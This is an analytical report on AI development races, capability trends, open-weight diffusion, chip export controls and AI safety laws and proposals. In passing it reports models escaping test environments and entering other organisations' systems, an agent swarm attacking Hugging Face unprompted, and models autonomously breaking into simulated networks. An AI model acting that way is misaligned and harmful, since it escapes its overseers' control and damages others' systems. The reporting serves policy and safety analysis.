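*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of such reactions. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

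A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when the parameter µ is high, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when µ is low.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so all of them choose the same safety level S. One team then considers lowering its level by a tiny amount d:

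1. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth S to it and losing is worth S(1 − e), a difference of Se, so it gains dSe/µ.
2. It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by d. This costs it d/n.
3. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at S = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they choose full safety.

More teams make the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by making its own AI riskier, but it still gains as much from a little extra speed. Greater enmity between teams also makes the race more dangerous, because it makes defeat worse.

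If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team can overtake it only by dropping to 0.2, which would give the second team an expected value of 0.2. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, the second team would gain by undercutting it.

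The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous in every column of the table when teams know more about capabilities, which surprised the three researchers. Adding teams also raises the risk, except at higher µ when each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk in that case is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

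### Luck, leads and information

In this model, the slightest advantage wins the race. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes much of the race to the bottom to that assumption. When two teams are level, a tiny cut in safety turns certain defeat into certain victory, so it always looks worth making. Teams that are ignorant of capabilities can't be sure a small cut will decide the race, which helps to explain why ignorance seemed safer.

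If luck plays some part in the race, a developer has to weigh the proportional fall in its chance of a safe result against the proportional rise in its chance of winning. Suppose that moving staff from safety to speed would cut the first chance by 1% and raise the second by 2%, both relative to their current values. The fall is half the size of the rise, so the move is worthwhile only if the developer would lose more than half the value it expects from its own victory when a rival wins instead. The move may never be worthwhile against a much more careful rival, because the rival's victory could be the better outcome.

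*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the Armstrong model for two competing states. The researchers found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety sharply to win if they are close. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge unless small leads were highly decisive. The researchers cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

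A large lead can make AI development safer. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a big enough subsidy to one developer produces as much safety as the government wants, because that developer can be careful and still win. But this requires the other developers to accept being behind. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high.

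### Rivals who can respond

The teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, while the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more capable AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

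In the simplest version, disaster occurs at a constant rate λ beyond the line. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or slow down to stay level with safety knowledge.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth when both race outweighs the danger to them, and no equilibrium based on the current state of the race has them pacing for good.
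- If λ is above (1 − g)α, slowing down pays even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.
- Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.75, two firms that expect each other to race will race, although each would earn more if both paced.

These firms care only about their own profits. They hold back because a disaster would destroy those profits and because breaking away would provoke the rival. Self-interest can therefore replace internal restraint, even without a regulator, if the danger is large enough and the firms estimate it correctly. But because they ignore everyone else's losses, they can still race when the danger is more than the public would tolerate. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of those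 losses.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm sees only what its rival has released, the rival can race in private and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten it. Their result points the opposite way from the Armstrong one, in which teams choose only once and use information to work out how far they must cut safety to win. Because the race continues in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can instead use information to catch a rival that breaks away.

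### One developer holding back, or all of them

Whether a developer should hold back alone depends partly on what it expects others to do. In Carlsmith's example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

The remaining values in the example are invented. Extinction counts as 0, a world led by your country as 1, and a world led by the rival as 0.5. The slower outcome counts as 0.75 if humanity survives. If both countries rush, we assume each has an even chance of finishing first.

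| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Your best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If the rival faces the mirror image of this table, the game is a stag hunt, in which cooperation holds as long as each side expects it from the other. People more often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if you value a world led by the rival at less than about 0.11 and the slower outcome at halfway between that and 1. Strong enmity can therefore undo cooperation even when both sides agree about the danger. Carlsmith adds that a country that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless.

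He calls slowing down alone "individual restraint" and slowing down together "collective restraint." A company might drop out of the race because it refuses to risk destroying humanity, even if someone else will. It could then put its resources into safety research that everyone can use.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The more firms there are, the larger the share of resources that goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try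 to win. One firm's restraint still has some value in the model, because rivals should slow down too if that firm can convincingly commit to more safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies that value. In the model, each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A lab that speeds up improves its own odds of winning a commercial prize, but considers only a third of the danger its speed adds.

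| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab holds back | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves 27% of what the common rule does, partly because its rivals slow down too. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have been about 61% if the rivals had kept to 50%. But if the prize is small compared with what a lab keeps whether it wins or loses, a little restraint by one lab makes its rivals speed up instead.

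The percentages describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose 50%, so the model can't show that real labs race because of the prize. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule still lowers it, to 3.8%.

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to follow the common rule would not hold, because each lab pursues only its own payoff and could gain by speeding up again. To keep the pledge without enforcement, every lab would need enough restraint to pass up that gain and would have to trust the other two to do the same.

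## Measurements of AI: whether scarcity or nature sets a limit

In the previous section's models, the damage depended on how many people had a dangerous capability and how many could reach it without meeting a filter. Those numbers would stay small without anyone's effort if AI stopped improving at a safe level, or if using it required something most people can't get. Scarcity partly limits nuclear weapons in this way, since every bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Measurements from late 2026 give little reason to expect the same of AI.

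### Whether capability is levelling off

The research group Epoch AI tracks progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near the top. The index avoids this by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

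Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record when they came out. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The line for models without this feature rises by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis with a different starting point, Epoch AI found a similar change, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. Progress on METR's measure, which is based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, also sped up in October 2024, by 40%.

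Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous high, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicts about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of that interval. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

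If models were close to a ceiling, new records would probably arrive late and fall below the trend line, and so far they haven't. The index can't rule out a higher ceiling, because growth that eventually levels off can look like a straight line for years. The index could also level off without a real ceiling if testers ran out of questions hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI concedes that a single number oversimplifies capability. If a model improved greatly at hacking but hardly at all elsewhere, its overall score would barely rise.

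Physics must set some limit on what a computer can do, but that limit protects people only if it keeps models from becoming able to cause serious harm. In hacking, the best models may already have that ability. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes tests of the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. Both models broke in on every run they completed, without human help. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a small, weakly defended network.

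Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons to be cautious about this result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Someone using the public version might not be able to do the same to a real company. But even if progress stopped tomorrow, the models would still have the skill they showed in the test.

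### Training a model and copying one

Training a leading model is very expensive, but the result is a file. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Running the model is harder because the parameters have to be in fast memory, but one server with eight recent AI chips can hold them, and people can rent such servers by the hour.

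Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier, or sometimes more recent ones, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (August 2025).

Using a finished model can be cheap even for difficult work. The AI Security Institute put the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on its simulated network at $168, and Thesis9 gives an estimate of $50 for the quickest. These sums exclude what OpenAI spent on training, which a user doesn't have to pay again. Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an offline test by Epoch's researchers, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

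AI's scarce inputs differ from uranium because a trained model can be copied without another training run, whereas a second bomb needs as much uranium as the first. Scarcity therefore limits who has a capability only as long as everyone who has the weights keeps them secret and nobody steals them.

Chips become scarce again for anyone who wants to use AI on a large scale, such as a state that wants to run a million agents at once. An attacker who needs only one successful run does not need many chips.

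### How long the best models stay exclusive

Some developers publish their models' weights, and the time they take to catch up with the best closed models is a rough measure of how long only a few developers have a capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that scored as high as a given open-weight model on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

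Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October 2026, scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

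Several other groups have measured the lag in their own ways. They include the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Mozilla in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 public and private benchmarks.

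| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General capability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity skill of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
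| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. Developers can tune a model to public tests, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in its training data, and its scores then overstate its ability. But even the longest lag in the table is under a year.

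In June 2026 the United States government briefly closed Claude Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equally good at attacking three new simulated networks, although neither completed the institute's hardest one. A verification programme for Mythos 5 can't keep that level of skill from people who can download a similar model.

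The developer of an open-weight model also cannot control who uses it after release. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning about AI. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies believe nobody can now confine these hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

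### Chips as the scarce input

Advanced chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because they are hard to make, only a few companies can produce them, and customs officers can stop them at a border. The United States relies on this when it restricts exports to China of the best chips and the equipment for making them. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

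*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Horinger has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computing, but only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. They say China has plenty of energy, and they blame export controls for the weaker performance and efficiency of Huawei's chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) also accounts for the number of chips each company makes, and estimates that Huawei's total computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's.

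Chip scarcity is real but only partly natural. Physics and engineering make the chips hard to produce, but the shortage in China also comes from export controls, which American officials could relax next year for the sake of trade. These controls are an institutional limit, and they fail the test of independence because they last only as long as officials want to keep them.

They also leak. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names three ways in which Chinese companies have stayed close to the American frontier:

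- They have used Nvidia chips that smugglers brought into China.
- They have rented Nvidia chips in data centres just outside the country.
- They have trained their own models on the outputs of the best American ones, a technique called distillation.

Smuggling is by nature hard to measure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. His testimony matters because Nvidia has commercial reasons to play the problem down, but he didn't say how many chips get through.

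Estimates are at least available for rented computing. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign computing in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Customs checks can't detect these rentals because the chips never enter China.

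By Parekh's account, Washington and the American AI companies moved against all three routes (chips, rentals and distillation) in November. He pictures the American lead growing from three to six months before the restrictions to nine months after them. If he is right, severe restrictions on all three routes together would extend the lead by a few months.

Chinese developers have about a tenth of the world's AI chips, and their results suggest that export controls have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best models are. This is tentative, because nobody knows how far those models would have lagged without the controls. A short lag also doesn't prove that a company could reach the frontier alone, because training on a leader's outputs, known as distillation, can keep it close behind without enabling it to overtake.

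### Cheaper training and compute thresholds

Regulators can also use computing power, or compute, to decide which models a rule covers. A compute threshold limits a rule to models whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This is attractive because developers know how many operations training will take before it starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, which weakens scarcity as a limit. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 results from language models between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

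Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a dangerous capability first appears in a model right at that threshold.

1. After eight months, a developer can reach the same capability with half as much compute, and the law no longer covers it.
2. After two years, or three halvings, an eighth is enough. With the range of Ho and colleagues, the saving is somewhere between threefold and 28-fold.
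3. To keep covering the capability, the regulator has to lower the threshold just as fast. The law then applies to more and more developers, most of them working on something harmless.

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the rate may differ for other skills and later years. A fixed threshold also misses people who download an open-weight model and adapt it, which takes only a small fraction of the compute used to train the original.

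There is still a good argument for compute thresholds. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that greater efficiency lets more people reach an existing capability and lets the richest developers get further with the compute they have. New dangers therefore tend to appear first among the developers with the most compute, who are also the easiest to find. A regulator can use a threshold to identify which frontier developers to watch, though the threshold won't keep existing capabilities scarce as efficiency improves.

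### What could still slow progress

Progress at the frontier may yet slow down, and the supply of chips already shows some sign of it. Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence of a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between generations of chips. Even the lower rate can't last long, because five years of it would multiply the quarterly additions by almost a hundred, and someone would have to build and pay for the factories and power stations. Investors could stop funding this growth while engineers still have plenty of ideas to try.

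In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined whether shortages of compute, power or data would break the trend before 2030 and judged that developers could probably overcome each one. Google DeepMind has an interest in that answer, and the forecast depends on investment continuing to grow exponentially. The faster progress since 2024 gives the forecast some support. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of training by reward, so a new method can sometimes make up for a shortage of an old input. A shortage may also affect only some countries. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how China's construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap with the United States.

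If one of these shortages slows progress, new dangerous capabilities will arrive later, and that delay could be very valuable. But a slowdown wouldn't restrict existing capabilities, and it could spread the most advanced ones more widely, because open-weight developers would catch up once the leading models stopped improving.

In the previous section's invented example, an open-weight route around the filter raised the expected number of disasters from 0.1 to 1.09 a year. Delaying the open-weight model by six months would prevent about half a disaster in total, while a natural limit that kept that route closed would prevent about one every year.

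A delay is worth more if people use it. Suppose software companies spend the six months repairing their products, which halves the chance that a later attempt succeeds. The yearly figure then settles at about 0.55 instead of 1.09, and the benefit outlasts the delay. The AI Security Institute values the lag for this reason, as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections.

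The lag also changes whose restraint matters. For the first few months, only a handful of companies have a new capability, and a decision by one of their chief executives or a rule that binds them can still keep it from everyone else. Once a comparable model can be downloaded, that decision has much less effect, and safety depends more on possible victims' defences and on the restraint of anyone who can afford to run the model.

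## What laws, accords and proposals actually limit

While only a handful of companies have a new capability, how much a rule can achieve depends on the powers it creates. A law can require a developer to disclose what it is doing or to let in an outside auditor. It can also let an authority block a model, or cap how capable a model may be. Disclosure and audits alert other people to a danger, but a determined developer can comply with both and still go ahead.

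The American state laws passed so far mostly require disclosure. Neither these laws nor the European Union's AI Act forbids a company to build a model with a dangerous capability.

### State laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. State officials can therefore learn about a dangerous model while only its developer is using it, but the law gives them no power to make the developer stop.

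The public learns less, because incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law and the office publishes only anonymised totals. Some secrecy makes sense, since attackers could use a detailed report to find a company's weaknesses. But customers and journalists can't tell which company had the incident.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company can also incur this fine by breaking its own framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. This usefully makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company still decides what to promise, so a cautious developer that promises a lot risks more fines than a careless one that promises little. The fine is also small, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered and well under 1% of the cost of developing a leading model.

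Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes earlier legislative proposals for third-party audits and a mandatory "kill switch" for certain AI, neither of which became law.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Legislators passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that they amend it, and she signed the final version in March 2026. The amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. From 1 January 2027, the largest developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York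 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amendment also changed which companies count as large, so the final law uses California's revenue threshold instead of the original bill's compute threshold. A revenue threshold doesn't go out of date as training gets cheaper, but it measures sales rather than danger. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before selling anything and avoid the heaviest duties.

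Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, once a year from 2028. An auditor can find that a company isn't doing what its framework promises, which officials might never discover from the company's own reports. But because the audit checks a company against its own framework, it won't stop a company that has promised very little.

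### What the European Union can block

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that lets an authority take a model away from users. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate the model and, under Article 93, ask the developer to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

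Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times the maximum for one violation in California.

The Act has a large gap for models still in internal use. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so a developer can build a dangerous model to study it. The Commission's power to withdraw a model has little effect if the company never sold it in Europe. A company that did sell it there could withdraw it and go on selling it elsewhere.

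European legislators have since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban shows that legislators can quickly prohibit a specific harmful use, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may be.

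| Law | In force | Disclosure | Outside check | Power to block a model | Cap on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yes | Yearly audit from 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Yes | Commission can evaluate | Yes, on the EU market | No |

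### A "morally binding" accord

The United States has no federal equivalent. The government has worked with developers through voluntary agreements whose terms aren't always public, and outsiders can't check whether a company is following terms they can't see. In August 2026, a White House meeting between officials and the largest companies produced a new voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the resentment of developers who were left out.

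The next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public. President Donald Trump and six executives signed it on 29 September 2026. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Three of these companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems.

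The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the model itself.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
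3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company acts on them.

The plan is careful on paper, and a company that built all four layers would probably be safer for it. But the last check is the company's own board. The auditor can report a failure to the board but has no power to act if the board ignores the report. The company also picks the auditor, since the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) has each company "partner with" one.

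Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. A company would be wrong to break a morally binding promise, but no court can enforce it and no official can fine the company for breaking it. A company that falsely told investors it was keeping the accord might get into legal trouble for misleading them, but not for abandoning the accord. So the promise binds a signatory only as far as its leaders care about keeping their word or about their reputation.

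The accord therefore looks like an external rule but depends on the signatories' own restraint, so it cannot replace that restraint. If the signatories lost their restraint, nothing in the accord would make them comply. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump compared the accord to a constitution. Unlike the Constitution that Madison defended, which gave each branch the legal means to resist the others, the accord gives nobody such means.

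It may still help as a complement. An executive who wants to spend money on monitoring can now point to a commitment signed by the chief executive, and employees can ask why a promised audit hasn't happened. But its coverage is limited, since neither Amazon, which released the open-weight model Ergo, nor any Chinese developer signed it.

The signatories and officials disagreed from the beginning about what they had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its text allows both readings because it mentions that laws might eventually make sense but doesn't commit anyone to supporting them.

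### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency laws were right while the dangers were unclear, but are no longer enough. Anthropic had helped to pass all three state laws. The paper proposes that the government treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and a power to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

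In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) next proposed slowing AI development, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because models are now advanced enough for researchers to learn from their faults.

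He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and did so without waiting for its rivals. Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call for a slowdown within two days (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). The companies gave up little by endorsing it, since none of them had to slow down until the others did.

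In late November, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to complete one whenever it started to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
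- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** This includes blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

He also wanted the government to be able to block internal use and training, as well as releases, through a defined procedure. No law in the table above grants that power. If Congress passed his proposal, officials could for the first time stop an American developer from building something dangerous. So far the proposal is only an essay, which he called an early outline.

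### How much time a waiting period buys

While a new model is in its waiting period, the company can keep training the model after it with older tools, so development is delayed by less than the full wait. For example, that next model might take 12 months of research with the old model's help but only 6 with the new model's, because the new one doubles the speed of research.

1. With no waiting period, the work takes 6 months.
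2. With a three-month wait, the company does 3 of the 12 months' work at the old speed.
3. The other 9 months' work takes 4.5 months at double speed, for a total of 7.5 months.

The three-month wait has delayed the next model by 1.5 months. In general, if a new model multiplies the speed of research by k, a wait of w months causes a delay of w × (1 − 1/k). The delay ranges from almost nothing when AI barely helps with research to almost the full wait when AI does nearly all of it. The rule therefore delays models most when recursive self-improvement is fastest, which is the situation that worries Amodei most.

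Lifland (2026) published an estimate from the AI Futures Project's far more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A 60- to 90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland supports the waiting period and wants a longer one.

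Lifland also supports the power to block models, but doubts that officials could use it without constant argument. The science of risk assessment is too immature to prove that a model is safe enough. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Counting chips is easier than judging a safety argument, so such a cap would probably be harder to evade by clever presentation. It would also slow harmless research, and the authorities would have to keep lowering it, as with a compute threshold.

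### Evaluators inside the company

All these rules depend on someone finding out what a company is doing. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took that sentence as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

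In Amodei's plan, evaluators embedded in an AI company would check for themselves whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Assessing the training process matters because a fault may be easier to see while engineers are introducing it than in a model that has learned to behave well in tests. Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's race model, evaluators could also reassure rivals by making it harder to race in secret.

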